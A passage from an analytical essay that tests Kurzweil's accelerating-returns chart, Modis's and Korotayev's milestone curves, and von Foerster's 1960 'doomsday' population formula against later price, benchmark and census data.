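On the chart's logarithmic scale, the points curved upward instead of forming a straight line. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001, so he was claiming superexponential growth. He argued that this happens because each technology improves exponentially until engineers exhaust it and switch to another, while cheaper computing attracts more money, which speeds up the next round of improvement.

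### The formula behind the curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives an equation for the curve. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and Y is the year, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this gives 10^−5 calculations per second, or one every 28 hours, and for 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion per second, a rise of 14.4 orders of magnitude. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and it would be under eleven months in 2026.

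The appendix also derives a curve of this shape from a simple model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = cW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, as e^(kt), and speed up the growth of knowledge in proportion. The equation becomes

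dW/dt = c × e^(kt) × W

and its solution is W = W₀ × exp((c/k) × e^(kt)), an exponential inside an exponential.

In the model, the growth rate of W is c × e^(kt), so it should rise exactly as fast as resources do. The growth rate in the fitted formula rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2% a year, so resources should have grown by only 1.2% a year. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, an increase of about 27% a year. The number of machines is a rough stand-in for spending on better designs, but the gap is enormous. The model therefore does not explain the formula, even though the formula may describe the points well.

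### Which errors a long chart can absorb

Ilkka Tuomi, the critic of Moore's law discussed in the previous section, also disputed individual points on this chart. He questioned the price it used for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe from around 1960. He objected that the chart placed Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a programmable mechanical computer, about half a century too late. Kurzweil answered that removing such points hardly changes the trend.

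He is right about the average trend. According to the formula, price-performance rose by 2.7 orders of magnitude between 1850 and 1900, so moving the engine back fifty years would put it that far above the curve. If the 49 machines were evenly spaced, an error of that size in the first one would change the average doubling time, a little over two years, by about three weeks. The error would matter more if early machines were scarce, but even twice the effect would be small. An error in the IBM 7090 would matter even less, because that machine is near the middle of the period, where an error in one point moves the whole line slightly up or down but barely changes its slope.

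A more basic problem is that, as Nordhaus notes, nobody built either of Babbage's machines during his lifetime. No money ever bought the engine's calculations, so the engine does not belong on the chart at any date.

In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, the researcher Katja Grace (2017) tried to measure recent progress but found that published prices and speeds conflicted, and that resolving one error usually uncovered several more. She supposed that long charts can still be meaningful because points accurate only to within three orders of magnitude are good enough when the trend covers ten or fifteen.

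The arithmetic supports her. Suppose each of 49 evenly spaced points could be anywhere from a thousand times too low to a thousand times too high. The typical error would be 1.7 orders of magnitude, and a straight trend that rises 14.4 orders would still have an R² of about 0.85. Random errors of this size would usually shift the estimated doubling time by only about 6%, or six or seven weeks.

The same errors would make growth over a single decade hard to measure. With five machines in ten years, the typical error in the growth rate would be 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a growth rate of 0.30 for annual doubling. A forecaster could not confidently tell a decade of annual doubling from a decade with no progress, let alone from a slowdown. Recent prices are better documented, so the real uncertainty is smaller. But a forecast for the next ten years needs the recent growth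 rate, which can't be estimated from machines built in 1908 or 1946, however well they fit the trend.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but some affect a whole era at once. Nordhaus had to link several measures of speed. Up to about 1944 he mostly used the time a machine took to add numbers. For later computers he used a formula that also accounted for features such as memory, and for modern ones he used standard test programs. One of his early sources is a 1909 report by the Burroughs company, which found its own adding machine six times as fast as a clerk. If a link between two measures is wrong, the estimates for all the machines on one side of it shift together, and adding more machines does not reduce that error.

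Even this has little effect on the average growth rate over the whole period. Nordhaus puts the total improvement over manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used. The two figures differ by a factor of 45, but the larger one implies an average growth rate only about 13% higher. The claim that growth accelerated is much more sensitive to error, because it compares one part of the century with another, and a bad link changes the apparent growth rate where one era meets the next.

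Removing a few disputed points also doesn't explain how Kurzweil chose the other machines, which his essay describes only as famous. Nordhaus included all 253 devices for which he could find minimal data on price and performance, a rule that someone else could apply. His data are therefore a better test of the acceleration than Kurzweil's chart with two points removed.

### Growth rates in other datasets

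AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's. The series largely agree for the period since the 1940s. Instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold about every five years in Nordhaus's data and in a series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, and every 5.6 years in one by Sandberg and Bostrom. Nordhaus's series and Muehlhauser and Rieber's share many figures collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so only Sandberg and Bostrom's is much of a check on the others. Sandberg and Bostrom also measured floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, the usual measure in science and AI), which became ten times cheaper every 7.7 years.

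The series do not support a steadily shrinking doubling time. Before the 1940s, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show a doubling about every six years, half as fast as Kurzweil claimed, and Nordhaus's data show computing becoming slightly more expensive. Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War. Growth then averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, but it was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. Those figures imply about 60% a year in the 1940s and 1950s. Sandberg and Bostrom's separate data also show growth slowing in the 1970s and 1980s before picking up again.

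So growth was slow, then fast, then slow, then fast again. Kurzweil described the last period accurately, since 80% a year means a doubling every 14 months. But he published in 2001, near the end of the fastest stretch on record, and a smooth curve drawn through that stretch keeps getting steeper.

Grace looked at the years that followed, using the theoretical speed of graphics processors (GPUs) and a collection of benchmark results for personal computers. Over the previous couple of decades, the price of computing had taken about four years to fall tenfold, but by 2017 it was taking about twelve. She called the finding tentative because her figures didn't connect neatly with the older series. AI Impacts, where she published it, puts the time for a tenfold fall at 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017.

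Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, reach a similar result with different methods. They matched the scores of ordinary processors (CPUs) on an industry benchmark with their inflation-adjusted prices, and took GPU data from the research group Epoch AI. The table converts the rates from all these studies into the same two units.

| Period | What was measured | Source | Tenfold gain | Doubling time |
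|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | Calculators | AI Impacts | 20 years | 6 years |
| 1960s and 1970s | Computers | AI Impacts | Over 8.8 years | Over 2.6 years |
| 1980–2001 | Computers | AI Impacts | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 5.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 11 years | 3.4 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 7 years | 2.1 years |
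| 2015–2022 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 71 years | 21 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 12 years | 3.7 years |

The 71-year figure for recent CPUs is an average of four benchmarks. The floating-point test that times a single task raises the average because price-performance on it got worse after 2015. Without that test, a tenfold gain took about 26 years. The benchmark data also come mostly from powerful servers, so they may not represent laptops or phones. The GPU estimate is more reliable, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 20 years, and it matches Grace's figure.

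Coyle and Hampton's summary puts the start of the slowdown after the mid-2010s, but their price data show the rate of progress halving after 2005, even when they combine CPUs and GPUs into one index. After 2015, the combined index depends almost entirely on the weight given to GPUs. A tenfold gain takes 54 years if GPUs make up 5% of computing by the end of the period, and 12 years if they make up half.

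A much more modest record also shows a slowdown. For *Trends in Computing*, Rik Blok (2011) tracked monthly prices in the advertisements of local Canadian shops, and kept adding data until January 2021. By then the processing speed that a dollar bought, measured through motherboards with their processors, was flat, with an estimated doubling time of 130 years and an uncertainty of more than 400 years. Hard drives were getting more expensive per gigabyte. His method gives most weight to the latest 18 months, so these figures describe the end of the record, when the pandemic was disrupting supply, rather than the whole decade. Looking back in 2025, though, Blok wrote that a dramatic slowdown had already been visible.

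His record also includes a shock that a trend line would not have predicted. Storage per dollar grew exponentially until floods in Thailand interrupted hard drive production in late 2011.

### The break in clock speed

Part of the slowdown after 2005 has a clear physical cause. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and for decades engineers made chips faster by running the clock faster. The computer engineer Norm Jouppi explained in a 2025 talk that they could do this because they lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, so a given area of chip used no more power even though it held more transistors. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it ended around 2004. After that, packing in more transistors meant more heat per unit of area, and clock speeds stalled.

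Kurzweil assumed in his forecasts that the old pattern would continue. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that circuits with twice as many transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years from 3 gigahertz in 2004, processors would run at about 6,000 gigahertz in 2026, but they still run at single-digit gigahertz speeds.

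The forum post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* complains that Kurzweil seems to have picked his examples and left out technologies that did not follow his law. It lists microprocessor clock speed among the book's many logarithmic graphs, but clock speed had itself stopped following the law by the time the book came out in 2005.

Computing power per dollar kept rising after clock speeds stalled. Engineers put several processing cores on each chip and got more work out of each clock cycle. By Blok's estimates, an Intel Core i7 did about seven times as much per cycle as a Pentium 3. GPUs went further by running many simple units in parallel. Kurzweil's defenders can fairly cite this as a new approach replacing an exhausted one. But parallel processing helped only with tasks that split into many parts, and it did not restore the old pace. Even in their better years, 2006 to 2015,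 GPUs improved more slowly per dollar than ordinary processors had between 2000 and 2005.

### How the forecasts turned out

The 2005 formula gave 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, which was Kurzweil's estimate of the power of a human brain. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares this with the data in Kurzweil's 2024 sequel. The real figure was about 100 times lower, or roughly 10^14.

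The formula's forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of a hundred. The formula reaches 10^14, roughly the actual 2023 level, in 2016, so hardware was about seven years behind schedule after eighteen years. The forecast failed because it assumed accelerating growth, and a plain exponential would have been much closer. Starting from the formula's own value for 2005 and continuing at the average growth rate since 1900 gives about 2.4 × 10^13 for 2023, which is too low by a factor of four.

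The sequel also changed the chart's data. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the data run from the Z2, a German relay computer of 1939, to a Google chip of 2023, and list the all-time leaders in price-performance, which makes the new chart a frontier series. Starting in 1939 removes the slow early decades that had made the old chart bend. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects updates on his work, Kurzweil describes the trend since 1939 as a smooth exponential with a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. That is 56 doublings, or one about every 18 months. He adds that a viewer can't see where one type of hardware ends and another begins.

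The curve looks smooth partly because of the chart's scale. If growth had continued at about 60% a year through the 1960s and 1970s, computing in 1980 would have been roughly 50 times cheaper than it was. On a chart that rises 17 orders of magnitude, that gap takes up a tenth of the height.

Forecasts from the same book can also differ widely. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) cites a forecast in the main text of about 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 in the early 2030s. The formula in the appendix gives 10^17 in 2026 and a hundred times that by 2032. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the sequel contains no numerical predictions about price-performance.

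A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, revived the accelerating curve and used it to make a testable forecast. The post adds a recent graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds it still on trend. According to the post, a plain exponential implies that computing will become about ten times cheaper from 2023 to 2030, while the century-long curve implies closer to a thousand times. The post treats the thousandfold drop as a serious possibility because the curve had held for 123 years, and any plain exponential forecast made a decade ahead during that time would have been too low.

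That last claim is wrong for at least two periods. A forecaster in 1960 who extended the growth of the previous twenty years would have expected computing to become nearly 10,000 times cheaper by 1980, but in Nordhaus's data it became less than 200 times cheaper. Someone who projected the growth of the 1990s forward from 2005 would also have guessed too high.

The figure of a thousand is uncertain. Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 260 times between 2023 and 2030, and the post's curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which would have to shrink quickly for the rise to reach a thousand times. The author stressed that the number was rough and guessed that the curve implied a rise of at least a hundred times. Even so, the two forecasts are far enough apart to test.

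A former chip designer replied with a simple backtest. In Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware at each date, the first hundredfold improvement after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one that ended in 2023 took eleven. So the doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.7, when it should have fallen if the curve were right. AI Impacts tried to confirm one of the list's entries in 2015 and couldn't, so the list is not a strong source. But its errors would have to be large, and all in the same direction, to hide a falling doubling time.

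The post's main defence is that any single technology slows down before another replaces it, so recent data always look too pessimistic. Such replacements have happened before, but by Nordhaus's dates, vacuum tubes lasted from 1942 to 1961 and separate transistors from 1956 to 1979, whereas the microprocessor has been the main technology since 1971. Past replacements don't show when the next one will come, and a forecast for 2030 depends on that timing.

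### Prices in 2026 and the effect of precision

Any measure of current progress depends on what counts as one calculation. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks work well at low precision, and chip makers have added special circuits for it.

The comments under the 2023 post show how much this matters. The post's table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, at $1,600, with about 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that this is the card's speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With its special circuits, the card performs 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,321 trillion if the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The same card is up to 16 times better value depending on which operations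 are counted. That difference equals more than fourteen years of progress at the recent pace of a tenfold gain every twelve years.

The choice can even reverse a ranking. The table puts Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip priced at $30,603, well ahead of the gaming card per dollar, because it compares the H100's fastest 8-bit speed with the card's 32-bit speed. When both use 8-bit numbers, the gaming card is about six times better value, and with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it is more than 20 times better. (Buyers of the H100 also pay for memory and fast connections, which neither figure includes.)

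A comparison over time has to use the same precision throughout. Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999 and was still its top gaming card at the start of 2026. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for that card and launch prices for both cards. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures include skipped operations on zeros.

| Precision | RTX 4090 (2022), trillion operations per second per $1,000 | RTX 5090 (2025) | Change |
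|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 52 | 52 | +2% |
| 8-bit | 826 | 838 | +2% |
| 4-bit on the newer card, 8-bit on the older | 826 | 1,677 | +103% |

At a fixed precision, price-performance hardly changed in more than two years, and correcting for inflation would add only about six percentage points. Nvidia's advertised speeds make it look as if price-performance doubled, because they count 4-bit operations for the new card and 8-bit operations for the old one. Cheaper cards also improved little. AMD's RX 7600, the card that the 2023 post added to Kurzweil's chart, delivered 79 trillion 32-bit operations per second per $1,000. The RX 9060 XT, launched in 2025 at $299, delivers about 86 trillion, or 8% more.

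These are launch prices for a few gaming cards, and shops have often charged more. They still help in judging the forecast for 2030, because its two versions already differ widely. Three years into the seven-year period, computing power per dollar would be about 2.7 times its 2023 level on the path to a tenfold gain, and about 19 times on the path to a thousandfold gain. At constant precision, these cards are behind even the slower path.

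Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2026. The AMD card falls short by a factor of more than 1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 5090 by a factor of about 60 with 4-bit numbers. The smaller gap matters to people who run neural networks, for whom low precision has made computing much cheaper. It is a poor guide to the century-long trend, because Nordhaus converted older machines to 32-bit units, as Coyle and Hampton note. Growth from lower precision is also limited, since going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave only one bit.

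## The chart of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Kurzweil's 2005 book extends the claim of acceleration far beyond computers. Its graph "Countdown to Singularity" runs from early life on Earth to the computer. (The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a time, around 2045, when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life.) According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, on the book's website, the horizontal axis shows each event's age and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line, with shorter gaps between more recent events.

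After hearing Kurzweil present graphs like this in a talk, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could line up Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

Kurzweil responds in the book that the line doesn't depend on his own selection of events. He plots fifteen lists of great events, including ones from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they show the same acceleration. If people with different interests choose different events and still produce the same line, one person's bias cannot explain it. How much this proves depends on how independent the lists are.

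### Where the lists came from

The lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, wanted to measure how the complexity of the world had grown since the Big Bang. He had no direct measure of complexity, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all major milestones are equally important, which gives

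complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

Under this definition, complexity rises whenever milestones get closer together.

Modis's first list had 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he collected thirteen lists with 302 dates in all. He sorted the dates into time intervals that get logarithmically wider further into the past, and chose the widths so that each interval contained one cluster. The clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted.

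In *The Singularity Myth*, a later review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) acknowledged the weaknesses of the data. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one list without dates, and Modis filled them in. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve lists "heavily biased" both. One more came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period and came with dates. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as if it were another list, and so arrived at fifteen independent sources.

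Without the average, the guesses and the list that Modis dated, twelve lists remain, and most cover only part of the period. They are real evidence that biologists and geologists also list more events closer to the present, but much weaker evidence for the twentieth century. Modis wrote in 2002 that he had added his own list partly because, of the other twelve, only Sagan's reached that century, and its calendar format made the dates imprecise. Each milestone from the last hundred years had only one entry.

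### Why the points fall on a line

Even fully independent lists would tend to produce a straight line on this kind of graph. Take events that happened 10 billion, 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on. The first gap is 9 billion years, the second 900 million and the third 90 million. Each gap is 0.9 of the event's age, so

log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9)

and the points lie exactly on a straight line. A different spacing changes only the constant. If each event is half as old as the one before, every gap is half of the event's age, and the line is slightly lower.

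The events don't have to be regularly spaced either. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, because the next event must happen between then and the present. The gap is much shorter only when two events on the list happened close together. On a graph that covers nine or ten orders of magnitude, gaps of 30% and 90% of an event's age look almost the same.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022) dates all 28 milestones. The table shows every third milestone, plus the last one that has a successor.

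| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 35% |
| First cells with nuclei | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 52% |
| First mammals | 210 million | 80 million | 38% |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | 11.9 million | 42% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Human DNA types diverge | 200,000 | 94,000 | 47% |
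| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Greek democracy | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Transistor, DNA structure | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Each of the 27 gaps is between 35% and 90% of its event's age. Their typical scatter around a straight line is 0.09 orders of magnitude, which gives an R² of about 0.999 by the formula in the first section.

If 28 events fell at random, with an equal chance of landing anywhere on the logarithmic age axis, some would nearly coincide and the scatter would rise to about 0.45 orders of magnitude. R² would still be about 0.97, so most of the close fit comes from spreading events over a logarithmic axis, whatever the events are. Modis's milestones are more evenly spaced than random ones, but his method probably explains much of that. He gave each cluster its own interval, and two events close together would usually have merged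 into one milestone.

The graph does give some information. A rising line shows that the events on the list crowd towards the present. Events at regular intervals, such as elections held every four years, would give a flat line, because the gap is the same at every age. This crowding could mean that important changes really have become more frequent, or that people remember and value recent events more.

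An example from Lanier makes the second explanation easy to believe. As a child in the 1960s, Lanier felt that social progress was accelerating towards its own singularity in about 1969. The steps included American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement. If these are dated to 1776, 1865, 1920 and 1964, the three gaps between them are 46%, 53% and 90% of the earlier event's age in 1969. Modis's last three gaps are 55%, 50% and 90%.

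Counting back from the present also hides any period when change slowed. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic development as slowing for the first few billion years. Events in the first million years after the Big Bang all have almost the same age today, so a graph of ages shows them as one point. Modis's first milestone, for example, is "Big Bang and associated processes".

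### What the chart can predict

If the gap is always about half of an event's age, an event a month old should have a successor within about two weeks. The blogger Kevin Drum pointed out in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

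Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, takes the argument further, saying that someone who had drawn the graph in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Modis's dates largely support this. With ages counted back from 1800, the gap between Greek democracy and the next milestone is 45% of democracy's age. The equivalent figure is 73% for the invention of zero and 93% for the printing press. The last points are somewhat high, but the graph would still look like a line heading for 1800. The elections show, however, that Kelly went too far in claiming that any graph with two logarithmic axes behaves this way.

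Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and after checking that the technology can keep improving. The milestone graphs were meant to show only that change had accelerated in the past. For forecasts, he pointed to another chart in the book, which shows how quickly people adopted technologies such as the telephone and television.

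This is a reasonable answer to Drum, and it means that the absence of weekly inventions does not refute Kurzweil's forecasts. It also means that the milestone chart does not support those forecasts, although its title describes it as a countdown. The chart can still be used as evidence of past acceleration, but that evidence is only as reliable as the lists of milestones behind it.

### Korotayev's reanalysis

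Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term trends in history, thinks that the line does reveal a real pattern. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took 27 of Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang, and turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the number of years. He then looked for the date that made the rates fit a simple curve most closely, and found

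milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. R² is 0.9989. This is hyperbolic growth, a kind of superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date, here 2029. Korotayev therefore criticised Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

Korotayev's main evidence that the pattern is real is a second list, of 20 turning points in the history of life and civilisation. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled it without knowing of Modis's work, and the two used no sources in common. The lists match poorly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten events and Panov seven. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same equation, with a date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how both men had chosen, described and dated their milestones,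 and that this agreement changed his mind. The equation also has the same form as one for world population growth, which the next section covers.

The agreement is less surprising than it looks. Korotayev's formula means that each gap is about 49% of the time left until 2029, which is the same constant share as in the table, counted from a slightly later date. He was especially impressed that the fitted power of the time remaining was very close to 1 for both lists (1.003 and 1.01). But any list spread evenly over a logarithmic age axis gives a power near 1, and even the random list above would usually come within 0.07 of it. The formula's numerator, about 2 in both cases, depends on how many events the compiler picked for each factor of ten in age. If each event is between a third and a half as old as the one before, the numerator is between 1.5 and 2.

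Two lists with different events but the same spacing could reflect a law of history or, equally, a shared habit of dividing the past into periods that get shorter towards the present. Korotayev's test can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same curve. Chronologies written centuries ago would be a better test, since if the habit explains the spacing, their events should get closer together towards the date of writing.

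The date of 2029 is also less secure than the R² suggests, because it depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving the date back to 2000 shortens the time between Greek democracy and that date by 1%, and the time between the transistor and that date by 37%. Panov, using a different method, had calculated a date of 2004 from his list.

Korotayev doesn't expect infinitely fast change in 2029 either. He reads the date as a sign that the old acceleration has to end, and thinks a slowdown began several decades earlier. World population followed a similar curve until the early 1970s.

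### Whether the next milestones arrived

Modis had made forecasts in 2002. He numbered the milestones and fitted two curves to each milestone's complexity, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. Under the exponential, each gap would be a little less than half as long as the one before. The first gap after the internet, which he dated to 1995, would last 13.4 years, the next 6.3, then 3.0, then 1.4. All the future gaps add up to about 25 years, so this "exponential" also reaches infinity around 2020. Under the logistic, change peaked in about 1990, and the next gaps would last 38, 45 and 69 years.

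The logistic curve fitted the data only slightly better than the exponential. Modis put the confidence level at 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential, and he wrote in his 2006 review that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

The exponential and logistic forecasts soon diverged enough to compare with events. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, noted that the exponential implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and that the first were already overdue. Modis's 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic predicted the next one for about 2033. In the paper first published in 2022, Modis added that nothing in the previous 25 years compared with the internet,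 DNA or nuclear energy.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then added the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That makes the latest gap 28 years, about twice as long as the exponential predicted and about three quarters as long as the logistic predicted. The logistic was closer, and the many milestones that the exponential predicted by 2020 have not appeared. This is fair evidence against extending the old pattern, but the size of both errors depends on what counts as a milestone.

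Modis defines a milestone as an event of maximum importance that breaks with the past, which leaves the choice of milestones to judgement. His formula doesn't help, because it assumes that all milestones are equally important and calculates each one's complexity from the gap that follows. Nobody can apply it to a recent event until the next milestone occurs. Someone who wanted to keep the trend exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing for 2015, and the definition wouldn't rule them out.

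The lists have also changed in ways that affect the gaps between milestones. The 2025 version has 14 milestones instead of 28, begins with the control of fire, and draws partly on 25 events suggested by ChatGPT. It dates the control of fire to 700,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens*, whereas the earlier list dated it to 325,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens*. In 2012 Modis mocked the suggestion that Facebook was a milestone, asking whether people would remember it in a thousand years, but the 2025 list includes social media in its AI milestone.

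Modis does offer a rule that other people could apply, which is that an event is major if it appears at least twice in the combined lists. The rule works poorly for recent events, because two of the four main lists, Sagan's and Boyer's, date from 2000 or earlier and cannot include the AI of 2023. Modis also considers whether milestones only seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better. He replies that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for people to remember well. That is plausible for the printing press and the steam engine, but it doesn't show that people in 2500 would still count the internet and AI as separate milestones. If they merged the two, the most recent gap would disappear.

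Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calls the method approximate but keeps the forecast of a next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing. A fair test of that forecast would need criteria for a milestone that are fixed before 2050 and judges who have not seen the curve.

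## World population and the forecast of infinity for 13 November 2026

Korotayev's equation for milestones has the same form as one that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted to world population in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. They calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The usual complaints about growth charts hardly apply to this one, because its points came from standard reference works, the curve fitted them closely, and the forecast was good for more than thirty years.

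### Why growth might speed up with numbers

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which leads to the logistic curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles do follow one. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might differ because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate compete with each other for food, whereas people can form a coalition and in effect play a single game against nature. A larger coalition may have better technology and safer lives. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

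growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Solving this for N gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the calendar year and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. The best fit to their data was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the arithmetic is easier with exactly 1. The yearly growth rate is then 1 divided by the number of years left. With 100 years left there are 1.79 billion people, and their number grows by 1% a year. With 50 years left there are twice as many people, growing at 2%, and with 25 years left there are four times as many, growing at 4%. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the final date. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

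Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect an infinite population. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall on 13 November, but that was also von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke and notes that von Foerster's paper gives the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

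Despite the joke, von Foerster and colleagues were seriously worried about population growth. They accepted that technology would keep feeding everyone, and concluded that their distant descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady, and calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. According to Time's 1960 news report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster, who had three children, used the equation to get attention for this argument and favoured heavy taxes on larger families.

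### How the authors chose their points

The paper uses 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They came from encyclopedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook, a United Nations bulletin and demographers' books. The paper excludes estimates that seemed to be copied from one another, a rule that someone else could apply. It also leaves 1958 out of the calculation without giving a reason. But the population in 1958 was about 2.9 billion and the formula gives 2.7 billion, so including that year would, if anything, have made the forecast date earlier.

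A typical point missed the curve by 7%. Kurzweil's chart of leading processors, by comparison, had typical errors of a factor of 1.4.

Von Foerster and colleagues also described a kind of backtest. With the evidence available in his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This gives some support to the shape of the past curve, but the agreement among their dates is no evidence that growth would keep speeding up, because all three rulers would have been fitting data from a time when it still was.

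"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also says that it extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true of time, but it badly understates how far the population is extrapolated. The population given by the formula doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and more than three times between 1960 and 2020.

### The forecast compared with the count

For each year, the table gives the population given by the formula, the actual population and the growth rate the formula requires. The dates for 3, 4, 5 and 7 billion come from *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, and the 1994 figure comes from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994). The counts for 2000 and 2020 are rounded standard estimates.

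| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula | Growth required per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.5% |
| 1976 | 3.66 | 4.0 | −9% | 1.9% |
| 1988 | 4.78 | 5.0 | −4% | 2.5% |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.6 | +1% | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | +13% | 3.7% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | +66% | 6.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +241% | 14% |

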